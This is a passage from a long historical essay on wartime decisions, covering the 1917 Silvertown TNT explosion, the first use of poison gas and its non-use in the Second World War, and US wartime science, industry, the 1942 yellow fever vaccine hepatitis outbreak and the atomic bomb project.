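At Silvertown, 63 workers in three shifts purified about 70 tons of TNT a week, according to The History of London's *The Silvertown Explosion*. They unpacked the crude TNT by hand and loaded it into a melting pot. The ministry's file *Precautions against explosions, fires, etc., at Brunner Mond T.N.T. works, Silvertown* begins on 17 November 1916, according to The National Archives' catalogue. About three weeks before the explosion, a government inspection found TNT on the floor and metal tools, which can strike sparks, inside the building.

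On the evening of Friday 19 January 1917 a fire broke out near the melting pot. Edward Greenoff, a police constable, stayed to warn away people who had come to their doors to watch. At 6.52, a few minutes after the fire started, about 50 tons of TNT exploded. The blast fatally injured Greenoff, wrecked the factory, the fire station opposite and several streets of houses, and damaged 60,000 to 70,000 buildings.

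The Silvertown explosion killed 73 people. Sixty-nine died at once, and Historic England's *Memorial in Silvertown, East London* lists them as 16 staff and 53 local residents. The youngest victim was four months old. The official summary counted 98 people seriously wounded and more than 300 slightly injured. Two New Zealand newspapers printed the cabled summary with different figures for the slightly injured, 338 in the Wanganui Herald's *The East London Explosion* (1917) and 328 in the Dominion's *The Big Munitions Explosion* (1917). Another 500 to 600 people were treated in the street for cuts and bruises. The toll would probably have been much higher during working hours, when the neighbouring factories were full.

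A Home Office committee heard 36 experts and witnesses. It could not establish how the fire began, since the two workers nearest the pot were dead, but thought the most likely causes were a spark from friction or impact, or spontaneous ignition. It found no evidence of sabotage but could not rule it out. Its report listed 29 earlier fires or accidental detonations involving TNT, judged Silvertown a totally unsuitable place for such a factory, and criticised Brunner Mond for negligence. The firm was probably right about the site in 1915, but it then ran the plant carelessly.

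The public learned very little of this. Wartime censors kept the factory's name and location out of the newspapers. The summary released on 27 March 1917, as the New Zealand papers printed it, covered the explosion's probable causes and casualties but not the choice of site. According to Hansard (1917), a junior munitions minister, Sir Worthington Evans, told the Commons in April that the full report would give the enemy information about making explosives. That was a reasonable argument for withholding the technical pages in wartime, but it hardly applied to the finding that the factory was in the wrong place, and it was even weaker after the armistice. The government still kept the report secret until 1957.

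The committee repeated the advice to regulate TNT as an explosive, but the government had not done so by June 1917, when a TNT factory at Hooley Hill, near Manchester, exploded and killed more than 40 people. In August the Ministry of Munitions brought TNT under the Explosives Act, and new factories needed a licence and safety checks. Britain was still at war and still needed TNT, so the rule was evidently compatible with wartime production.

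### Which limits held

Workers had more protection than Silvertown's residents. Local munitions tribunals, each with a chairman and assessors, tried offences under the Act and could overrule an employer who unreasonably refused a leaving certificate. An amending Act in January 1916 added judges to hear appeals. Fyfe, who had experience of the Glasgow tribunal, noted that many early cases were about refused certificates.

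Workers got more protection from their numbers than from the tribunals. In July 1915 the government extended the strike ban to the South Wales coal mines during a dispute there. About 200,000 miners struck anyway, and Lloyd George settled within days, largely on their terms. The government could not fine or imprison so many men whose coal the navy needed. UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915* acknowledges that strikes continued throughout the war. After another wave of strikes in the engineering works in May 1917, a new Act that August abolished leaving certificates, which workers had hated because they let employers keep men who could earn more elsewhere. The ban on strikes stayed in force.

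The Health of Munition Workers Committee, which Lloyd George set up in 1915, could only advise, but it could show that very long hours were wasteful. Its investigators measured the output of women making shell parts and found that shorter weeks often reduced production little or not at all. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed their figures in 2015 and found that workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Protecting workers therefore also helped the war effort, which made it much easier for ministers to listen than it had been in Moulton's case.

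The government also promised the unions in writing, first in the Treasury Agreement and then in the Act itself, that the old working rules would return after the war. It kept the promise with the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act of August 1919, which gave employers two months to bring the rules back and required them to maintain the rules for a year. Much of the burden of this promise to men fell on women, many of whom lost skilled jobs as a result. Ministers had made the promise because they needed union members to keep working. The people living around the Silvertown works had no comparable bargaining power, and nobody appears to have consulted them.

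Most of the wartime powers lapsed, which counts against the ratchet that Higgs described. The Munitions of War Act was temporary by its own terms, Parliament had repealed it by the end of August 1919, and the ministry closed in 1921. But officials remembered how the controls had worked. In the summer of 1940, weeks after the fall of France, the government again banned strikes and imposed arbitration, and in 1941 it again stopped workers in essential industries from leaving their jobs without permission.

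## Poison gas: adopted in 1915, withheld from 1939 to 1945

Germany and Britain both ran short of shells in the autumn of 1914, and the German army turned to poison gas partly to get round the shortage. It released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain retaliated with chlorine five months later. In the Second World War both countries held large stocks of gas and faced defeat at some point, but neither used gas on the battlefield.

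### The German army goes to the chemists

After the German advance on Paris failed at the Marne in September 1914, Max Bauer, a staff officer at army headquarters, proposed using chemicals against troops in trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, the new chief of the general staff, set up a committee of officers, scientists and industrialists, including Carl Duisberg of the chemical company Bayer. According to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), the proposal suited the chemical firms because by-products of explosives manufacture might serve as weapons. The British blockade had cut off the firms' export markets and the Chilean saltpetre from which Germany made its explosives.

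Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, was already working on the shortage. Before the war he had found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and factories could turn ammonia into the nitrates that explosives need. Without that process the German army would probably have run out of munitions in 1915. His institute also looked for substitutes for other scarce materials, and this work led it from explosives to irritant gases. In December 1914 an explosion in the laboratory killed one of his chemists, Otto Sackur, and blew off another's hand. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) describes how the institute soon gave up explosives for gas.

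The army's early attempts failed. A sneezing powder fired at Neuve-Chapelle had no effect, and tear-gas shells did little on the Eastern Front in January 1915 because the liquid barely evaporated in the cold. The front was still deadlocked, so Falkenhayn asked for something lethal. Haber proposed chlorine, which German firms already made in bulk and which is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches. He wanted to fire it in shells, but the army was short of them, so he suggested releasing it from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

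Haber volunteered in August 1914, so the army did not need to compel him. After Ypres the Kaiser promoted him from sergeant to captain. The army took command of his institute at the beginning of 1917, and later that year the institute had about 1,500 staff. The scientific society that ran the institute and the foundation that had paid for it made only muted complaints.

### Reading around the Hague declaration

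In the Hague declaration of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Germany, France and Britain had all accepted it by 1907. The German army read it literally, reasoning that a cylinder was not a projectile and that spreading gas was not the sole object of a shell that also contained explosive. Haber defended German gas warfare in these terms to a parliamentary committee in the early 1920s, although he also said that Falkenhayn was responsible for any breach of the law.

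The argument was seriously weak because a separate Hague rule banned poison and poisoned weapons however an army delivered them. NDU Press (2020), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, notes that hardly anyone disputed that the gases were poison. Haber also pointed out, correctly, that French soldiers had fired grenades filled with an irritant, ethyl bromoacetate, in August 1914. But those grenades had been ineffective, and chlorine was meant to kill. Even so, the British prime minister, Asquith, partly accepted the German reading, telling the king four days after the attack at Ypres that using cylinders was "not perhaps an infraction of the literal terms" of the declaration.

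Many senior German officers detested the idea of using gas. According to the historian Simon Jones, two commanders objected on moral and military grounds. One, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and that the wind, which mostly blows from the west in Flanders, would favour the Allies. Falkenhayn also had doubts but went ahead, and the Germans believed the Allies' chemical industry was too small for them to retaliate in kind. General Berthold von Deimling, who agreed to try the gas on his part of the front, later wrote that war was self-defence and knew no rules.

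Haber's wife Clara, also a chemist, killed herself ten days after the attack. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fritz Haber's Experiments in Life and Death* says she publicly begged him to stop. Historians in the volume by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues consider her reputation as an outspoken pacifist partly a myth, so her objection is less certain than the generals'.

### Ypres and the reply

The German army abandoned a trial of chlorine at its proving ground near Cologne because the gas was too dangerous, and decided to test it in battle. On 22 April 1915, after calling off seven attempts because of the wind, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front near Ypres. The French troops opposite fled. By one count the gas killed about 1,000 men and injured 5,000. Allied propaganda put the dead at 5,000, and recent research suggests casualties were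 lower than historians once assumed.

The Germans took 60 guns and a good deal of ground but not Ypres, because Falkenhayn had doubted the weapon and put few reserves behind it. Haber's belief that a full offensive would have won the war is hard to accept, since for the next three years attackers on the Western Front repeatedly broke into trench lines but could not get far beyond them, even with reserves. But the army had certainly used its one chance to surprise the enemy with gas on a trial. We would expect such haste if Kuo's theory of reckless innovation applies in wartime.

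Sir John French asked London for gas of his own the next day. Kitchener replied that he must consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". He sent two scientists to France to identify the gas. When they returned, he told one of them, the chemist Herbert Baker, to "do his damnedest" to let Britain retaliate. In France, generals made the decision with little involvement from politicians.

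Britain first used chlorine on 25 September 1915 at Loos, where General Haig was short of heavy shells and counted on gas to make up the shortage. The wind turned in places, and the cloud gassed hundreds of British soldiers. Britain suffered more than 50,000 casualties in the battle and gained almost no ground. The British also fired mortar bombs that held only gas, which is why Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, names Britain as the first country to break the letter of the Hague declaration.

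In 1917 Haber told General Ludendorff, who was directing the German war effort with Hindenburg, that using mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before the Allies made it too. Germany first used it that July. British chemists identified it within three days, and French factories were producing it a year later. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war and injured 1.3 million, but it gave neither side a lasting advantage.

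### The ban of 1925

Britain continued its gas research after the war. The testing ground it had opened in 1916 at Porton Down in Wiltshire had more than 900 staff by 1918. In May 1920 the Cabinet secretly accepted advice to speed up the work, on the ground that nobody could study defence against gas without also studying attack. A month later Winston Churchill, then war secretary, told the Commons only that Porton would stay open until the League of Nations had decided its attitude to gas. Porton Down is still open, which supports Higgs's view that wartime institutions can outlast a war.

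Diplomats rebuilt the ban with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all similar liquids, materials and devices, as well as bacteriological weapons. This wording covers gas released from cylinders as well as gas fired in shells, so it closed the gap that Germany had used in 1915. But the protocol had no inspectors or penalties, and countries could still make and store gas. Britain and France reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice the protocol was a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

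*Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, argues that the Geneva Protocol owed much to luck. To win tariffs and budgets, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments had exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban. Delegates accepted it largely because they thought it repeated the 1899 promise and would change little. The resulting treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol copied its wording. Although the 1899 promise had failed in 1915, it made a better rule easier to agree on.

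When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all promised to observe the protocol, but none trusted the others to do so. Britain had already given out more than 30 million gas masks.

### The invasion beaches, 1940

In June 1940 France was collapsing and the British army had left most of its heavy equipment at Dunkirk. General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed. His staff objected. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, the director of home defence wrote that Britain would be throwing away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in exchange for a minor tactical surprise, and that retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Major General Henderson thought some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

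Churchill, now prime minister, took Dill's side on 30 June and saw no need to wait for the Germans to use gas first. *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940), an Air Staff paper, quotes his minute of 28 September, which took a different line: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." The danger had eased by then, because Hitler had postponed the invasion eleven days earlier. The minute was mainly about bombing German civilians, so it does not prove that Churchill had given up the plan for the beaches.

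The Germans never landed, so nobody had to make the final decision about using gas. Schmidt argues that the Allies would have used it whenever the military situation required it, however poorly prepared they were. The events of 1940 are his strongest example, and they give the least support to the idea that the ban could survive the threat of defeat.

### Churchill's request of July 1944

Churchill was again tempted to use gas in 1944, when Britain was winning. From June, German flying bombs were killing thousands of Londoners, and he expected rockets to follow. On 6 July he asked the Chiefs of Staff to consider using gas if it became a matter of life or death, or if it would shorten the war by a year. He wanted sensible people, not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", to study the question in cold blood. He called it absurd to consider morality, since everyone had used gas in the last war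 and both sides now bombed cities, which people had once thought a crime.

The planners therefore answered on military grounds. They thought the best method was a single massive blow by every long-range British and American bomber. Phosgene could hit 20 German cities, or mustard gas 60. But they advised against it for several reasons:

- Germany would retaliate at once, chiefly against London.
- After five years of war, the British public might resent a gas attack that its own government could have avoided.
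- Germany might make Allied prisoners work in contaminated areas.
- In France, gas could help to break the German line, but it could also slow the Allied advance and turn civilians against the Allies.

General Ismay, Churchill's military adviser, added that Germany's rulers could control a cowed population under gas attack, whereas the British public was in "no such inarticulate condition". He thought a democracy had more to fear from an exchange of gas, even if it dropped far more than its enemy.

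Churchill gave way on 29 July but was not convinced, according to Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). He complained that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time, and he asked to return to the matter when things got worse. Schmidt doubts that the Allies had enough gas for the attack the chiefs described. He speculates that the chiefs may have exaggerated their readiness to satisfy Churchill while arguing against using it.

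### Germany's unused nerve agents

In 1944 Germany had the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which Britain and its allies knew almost nothing about. German chemists had discovered them in the late 1930s while looking for insecticides. Both are far deadlier than phosgene, and Germany had made some 12,000 tons of tabun by the end of the war.

In the early years Germany did not need gas, because it was winning without it. Legro (2000) explains in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that the newest agents were not ready when the war began and that raw materials were short. By 1944 these reasons were weaker, because Germany was losing and had filled large numbers of shells and bombs with tabun. But the Allies now controlled the air over Germany and could have dropped far more gas than they received. According to post-war testimony, Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company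 IG Farben, also told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. If so, Hitler was deterred partly by a mistaken belief.

The German army became more careful with its gas as the country collapsed. In February 1945 it ordered its stocks moved away from the advancing Allies and gave them priority for scarce transport, fearing that an accident might give the enemy an excuse to start using gas. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the land for 20 kilometres around. Commanders then recommended stopping the transfers and telling the Allies where the gas was. Hitler refused, but he did not use the gas. These details come from *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994), which also cites a historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers ignored him.

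### Three explanations

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint. It was the main objection to using gas in July 1944 and one of the objections in 1940. It also fits the contrast with 1915, when Germany expected no retaliation. But Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though they expected retaliation. Nor does fear explain American restraint towards Japan, which by 1944 could have done little harm to the United States with gas. Price and Tannenwald point out that gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands.

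Legro argues that armed forces hold back weapons that do not fit their way of fighting. He compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments also condemned between the wars. The German navy had built its plans around submarines and the Royal Air Force around bombers, and the limits on both kinds of attack soon broke down. The British and German armies disliked gas because they remembered how civilian chemists had interfered in the First World War. German officers also thought that gas would slow down fast-moving attacks, and in 1944 the Royal Air Force did not want to carry it in place of explosives.

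His best evidence is how these armies treated accidents. In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge and killed several Germans. The German command correctly assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from publicising it. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The gas poisoned sailors in the water and drifted over the town, but the Allies hid the cause for as long as they could.

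Legro's theory explains deliberate decisions less well. Dill was head of the British army when he proposed gas, and German officers' disgust did not stop Falkenhayn in 1915. The historian Bret Devereaux goes further than Legro in *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (ACOUP, 2020), arguing that modern armies gave up gas because it does not work for them. That is plausible for an army that attacks quickly, but gas is most useful to a defender trying to slow an advance, which was Britain's position in 1940 and Germany's in 1944.

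Price and Tannenwald think the ban itself was a large part of why armies had never come to treat gas as an ordinary weapon, as they had tanks and bombers. Once gas was illegal to use, ambitious officers had little reason to build a career on it, and The Trench (2018), a website on chemical disarmament, describes how armies gradually forgot how to fight with it. The ban also put all gases in a single category, so even a small attack with a mild agent would have violated it.

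Ordinary soldiers seem to have shared this attitude. In a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, 24 percent favoured starting gas warfare against Japan and 67 percent favoured it only in reply, the same line that the Geneva Protocol drew, according to *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*. Churchill, by contrast, had no moral objection to gas, but he saw his "parsons" as a political obstacle. The ban could therefore restrain a leader who did not believe in it, as long as he thought other people did.

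### Where restraint stopped

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore good evidence of Japanese gas attacks because it feared a gas war in India. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence. Price and Tannenwald link such cases to an old idea that the rules of war applied only between "civilized" countries, and Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to count as one.

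The largest exception was inside German-held Europe, where the Nazi regime murdered millions of Jews and many other people, a large share of them with carbon monoxide and the pesticide Zyklon B. The camps make it hard to believe that Hitler withheld gas on the battlefield out of personal aversion, which some writers trace to his own experience of gas in 1918. Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* recounts that in September 1944 a Jewish group in the United States asked the American military chiefs to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing by gas stopped. President Roosevelt had already promised to answer gas attacks on any Allied population, but the United States did not make the threat.

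Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason that even losing armies held back gas, since restraint failed where the victims could not retaliate. But that fear depended on a clear limit, and the protocol set one that neither side could pretend it had not crossed. Another reason was that leaders had to go through officers who did not want to use gas and could give practical reasons for refusing. The Germans who objected to gas in 1915 had no such help, because the rule then in force had gaps and Falkenhayn did not expect retaliation. The Americans did not use gas against Japan during the war, but they dropped two atomic bombs on it in August 1945, when no treaty mentioned such weapons and Japan had none.

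## The United States, 1940 to 1946: science and industry after the fall of France and Pearl Harbor

The United States began organising its scientists for war in June 1940, eighteen months before it entered the war, because France was collapsing. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, was then president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. According to the institution, now called Carnegie Science, the German invasion of France in May convinced him that the country had to mobilise its scientists at once. On 12 June, two days before German troops entered Paris, he showed President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee, which Roosevelt approved in about ten minutes.

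The French defeat probably explains the speed of that decision better than it explains the plan. Bush had already won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, and cleared the idea with the armed forces, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the atomic bomb. The presidents of Harvard and MIT and the head of Bell Labs supported him. Some people protested that a small group of scientists and engineers had bypassed the established channels to get money and authority for new weapons. In his 1970 memoir, quoted in the blog post *2. Weltkrieg* (2017), Bush agreed, "That, in fact, is exactly what it was." The case differs from Posen's theory, in which political leaders force change on the armed services after a defeat, because private citizens proposed the change and the defeat was another country's.

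### How the research office worked

The committee started with eight members, no laboratories and money from the president's discretionary budget. At its first meeting, on 2 July, it decided to pay universities and firms to do the research. Until then, the federal government had funded very little outside research except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes contracts that named a problem and a date for a final report but left the method to the researchers. The committee could review a project within a week, and work usually began on a letter of intent, weeks before the contract was signed. Most contracts ran for about six months, and the committee extended them if the work was going well.

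The committee's first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often on problems close to their own business, and they might have ended up paying to use their own staff's ideas. After long negotiations, the committee gave contractors the first right to patent their inventions. The government took a free licence for military use, though it had asked for one covering all government uses. The committee kept the stricter terms for large university laboratories where it supplied much of the equipment.

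In June 1941 Roosevelt replaced the committee with a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with Bush as director and a budget from Congress. The old committee became one of its branches, and a new branch covered medicine. Scientists ran the office at every level, although army and navy officers sat on its committees and helped choose problems. Bush reported directly to Roosevelt. He rarely used that access, but other agencies knew he had it. When the Naval Research Laboratory treated the office as a competitor, Bush lobbied other naval offices until he got his way.

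Most leading scientists had joined the office's research before Japan attacked the United States. By October 1941 it involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, as ranked in a standard directory. The main effect of Pearl Harbor was to increase funding. Spending was $6.2 million in the first financial year, $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third, and it eventually totaled $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices.

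The largest programme was radar, which depended on the cavity magnetron, a British invention that made small, powerful radar sets possible. A British mission brought it to the Americans in the autumn of 1940, when German bombers were attacking London and Britain had no spare factories to exploit it fully. The office funded the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed much of the Allies' radar and employed more than 4,000 people at its peak. Other contracts produced the proximity fuze, which uses radio waves to explode a shell close to its target, and helped firms mass-produce penicillin.

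Gross and Sampat warn that much of this history comes from the men who ran the office, who had their own views on science policy to promote. Gross and Sampat's statistical work depends less on those memories, because it matches the records of more than 2,200 contracts with American and foreign patents. They compared fields that the office had funded heavily with other fields, and counties that received a lot of money with counties that received little. By 1970, American patenting in the heavily funded fields was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*. In communications and electronics, a doubling of a county's wartime patents was associated with 60 to 65 percent more manufacturing jobs in the 1970s.

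The office chose places that were already good at research, so the comparison has to separate its effect from their existing strength. Gross explained in an interview, the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), that the favoured counties had more patents before the war but that their patenting was not growing faster. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, patenting was stable in the 1930s, roughly doubled towards the end of the war, fell back and then began a long rise that other Massachusetts counties did not share. The gains were concentrated in counties that already had many patents in the same fields, so the war seems to have enlarged existing centres. Some of the later growth must be due to the armed forces' heavy spending at MIT and similar places during the Cold War.

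### The end of civilian car production

Manufacturers moved more slowly than scientists. In May 1940, as German tanks crossed northern France, Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft a year. Over the next few months, the government made military orders more attractive by creating a public corporation that built factories and leased them to firms, and by passing a tax law that let companies write off their own new plants over five years. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, wrote in his diary that business in a capitalist country would not work for a war unless it could make money doing so. The government could also coerce firms, since the conscription law of September 1940 let the president issue priority orders and take over the plant of any firm that refused them.

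Carmakers took defence orders but kept making cars, which were selling very well. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using the industry's idle capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. The firms replied that their machine tools were unsuitable for aircraft, and nothing came of the plan. In the summer of 1941 the government ordered carmakers to cut output in stages, but they still made about 3.8 million cars that year.

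The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 killed about 2,400 Americans and ended the argument within weeks. The government stopped sales of new cars to the public on 1 January 1942 and rationed the remaining stock to doctors, police forces and others who could show a need. Roosevelt set up the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, with authority over industry and scarce materials. The last civilian cars left the assembly lines in February, and in 1943 the whole industry made 139. The government had held the power to give military orders priority for more than a year, but the attack made it politically possible to use that power on the country's largest manufacturing industry.

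Conversion still took time. The government began financing Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941, but the plant did not reach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944. Most firms profited from war production, although a 1942 law let the government reclaim excessive profits. Roosevelt seized dozens of plants during the war, mostly because of labour disputes. In April 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied an order to extend a union contract. Carmakers returned to civilian production in 1945, and most production controls soon lapsed, but Congress revived many of them in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

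### The Truman Committee

Congress was already investigating military contracts when the United States entered the war. In March 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman, a senator from Missouri who had heard about waste at an army camp in his own state. A week after Pearl Harbor, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, suggested that Roosevelt have the committee closed, arguing that answering its questions would distract officials from the war. Truman kept it going partly by staying out of military strategy. He had read about a congressional committee that interfered with Lincoln's generals during the Civil War and did not want to repeat its mistakes.

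In its best-known case, the committee reported in 1943 that a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio had been selling the army defective aircraft engines, and that superiors had pressured army inspectors who objected. The army disputed the report at first, but its own investigation confirmed much of it, and a court martial later convicted three officers of neglecting their duty. Wartime urgency had weakened the army's inspections, and senators who had no production target to meet were able to restore them. Admirers have credited the committee with saving as much as $15 billion, but the waste it prevented can't be measured.

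In June 1943 Truman's investigators asked about a huge project near Pasco in Washington State, where the army was building reactors to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Stimson telephoned to say the work was secret and that he was one of only a few men who knew its purpose. Truman agreed at once to leave it alone. He received a full explanation in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him president.

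### The yellow fever vaccine

In 1942 a yellow fever vaccine gave American soldiers a disease that put about 49,000 of them in hospital. The vaccine came from the International Health Division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity whose scientists were among the leading experts on yellow fever. They had developed it in 1937, and it contained a weakened live virus that dies quickly in plain or salt water. To keep the virus alive, the laboratory in New York added serum, the clear part of blood, from human donors.

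Doctors had linked jaundice, a sign of liver disease, to yellow fever vaccination well before the war. In England, G. M. Findlay and F. O. MacCallum had counted 89 cases among 3,100 people vaccinated by 1938, mostly several months after the injection. They suspected an unknown virus from a donor's serum. In Brazil, three bad batches in 1939 and 1940 led to more than 1,000 cases and at least 32 deaths. The laboratory in Rio de Janeiro stopped using human serum at the end of 1940. Early in 1939, an American government scientist had recommended a vaccine without serum.

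Demand from the armed forces began in June 1940, when a scientific committee asked the Rockefeller laboratory to keep 100,000 doses of yellow fever vaccine ready. In January 1941 the army ordered vaccination for troops stationed in the tropical parts of the Americas. Military authorities later extended the order to all troops, because units might have to move quickly between theatres and nobody knew whether Japan would invade a region with yellow fever. Deliveries to the army rose from 120,000 doses in November 1941 to 815,000 in March 1942. By then the laboratory had supplied about 7 million doses to the American and British forces and other users.

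Its scientists knew about the earlier jaundice and thought they had dealt with it. *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944) reports that they had blamed it mainly on contaminated stocks of the vaccine virus. They therefore took their stock from Colombia, where doctors had vaccinated more than 600,000 people without a reported case of jaundice, and they heated the serum. They also had a reason to distrust Brazil's new serum-free vaccine. In 1941 some people who received it developed encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and Brazil suspended vaccination for several months. Investigators later traced the encephalitis to the strain of virus used, but this was not yet clear when the New York laboratory was expanding production.

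Other writers are more critical. *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* attributes the failure to scientific arrogance, arguing that American scientists distrusted a warning from a country they considered less developed. Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s*, argue that a thorough search of the literature would have prevented the outbreak. They cite an 1885 report that 191 of 1,289 workers at a Bremen shipyard developed jaundice after smallpox vaccination, while none of 500 men who received material from a different source did. Such reports are much easier to interpret now that we know about hepatitis viruses, but the New York laboratory could have taken simple precautions without understanding the cause. In Colombia, staff had watched donors for a month or more after taking their blood,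 whereas investigators in 1942 could find no medical history for two-thirds of the New York donors.

Jaundice broke out in army camps in California in March 1942. Wilbur Sawyer, who directed the Rockefeller programme, went to investigate with Johannes Bauer, who had helped develop the vaccine. According to the National Library of Medicine, an early letter shows that Sawyer still hoped the vaccine was not responsible. Their records soon showed that it was. Nine batches, about 15 percent of the army's doses, accounted for 88 percent of the reported cases. On 13 April the team advised suspending the newer batches, and two days later the army's surgeon general stopped using all vaccine from the New York laboratory.

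The disease took 60 to 150 days to appear, so speed was especially dangerous. Six of the nine bad batches dated from before Pearl Harbor. The three worst, which the laboratory made between 5 and 9 February 1942, caused more than half of the reported cases. The army was injecting them by early March, when the first men made ill by the November batches were only just reaching its hospitals. Animal tests could not have caught the problem, because the virus did not infect the animals the laboratories used. The only effective test would have been to vaccinate a small group from each batch and wait several months, which the army would not have accepted. But it could have vaccinated far fewer people, because yellow fever had never established itself in Asia or the Pacific, where many of the men were going.

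Thomas and colleagues count 49,233 hospital admissions for hepatitis in 1942, nearly all due to the vaccine, and 84 deaths. Patients stayed in hospital for 49 days on average, depriving the army of the equivalent of two and a half divisions. Many more men were infected without falling ill. In 1985 researchers tested the blood of 597 veterans and found signs of past hepatitis B in 97 percent of those who had received the bad vaccine and had jaundice, 76 percent of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13 percent of those who had received the later vaccine. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987) estimates from these results that the vaccine may have infected about 330,000 people. Very few became long-term carriers.

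The army restricted vaccination to people going to or through areas with yellow fever, and the laboratories removed serum from the vaccine while the investigation was still under way. By the end of 1942 the New York laboratory had supplied more than 4 million doses of the new type, and the army recorded no hepatitis from it. Removing the serum took only weeks or months, which suggests that the laboratory could have done it before the mass vaccination began. Sawyer's team published its findings in a long report in 1944, during the war. Britain, by comparison, kept its report on the Silvertown explosion secret for forty years.

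### A bomb to match Germany's

The atomic bomb project began with fear of a rival and owed little to battlefield setbacks. In August 1939, before the war started, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee that October. Bush's organisation took over the committee in June 1940 and removed its military members. In 1941 a British study concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October. Bush's colleagues met in Washington on 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, to organise it.

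Once the work moved from research to building a weapon, the scientists lost control of it. The army, under General Leslie Groves, had taken over the research contracts by 31 March 1943, according to the US National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The government also changed the contracts so that it owned the patents. Senators had attacked the chemical company DuPont in the 1930s for profiting from the First World War. DuPont did not want that reputation again, so it agreed to build and run the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

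In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists had made little progress toward a bomb. Work still sped up at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. The project's leaders had never treated Germany as the only target, and in May 1943 the committee supervising Groves had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific.

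### Rotblat, Franck and Szilard

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. According to The Independent, he had overheard an American general say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The evidence for this is Rotblat's own recollection, but the remark is plausible because he identified the general as Groves, who testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

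Rotblat's departure had no effect on the project because his colleagues did not know why he left. *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post that quotes his 1985 essay, recounts that security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying and that he could not tell the other scientists why he was leaving. His belongings disappeared on the train home.

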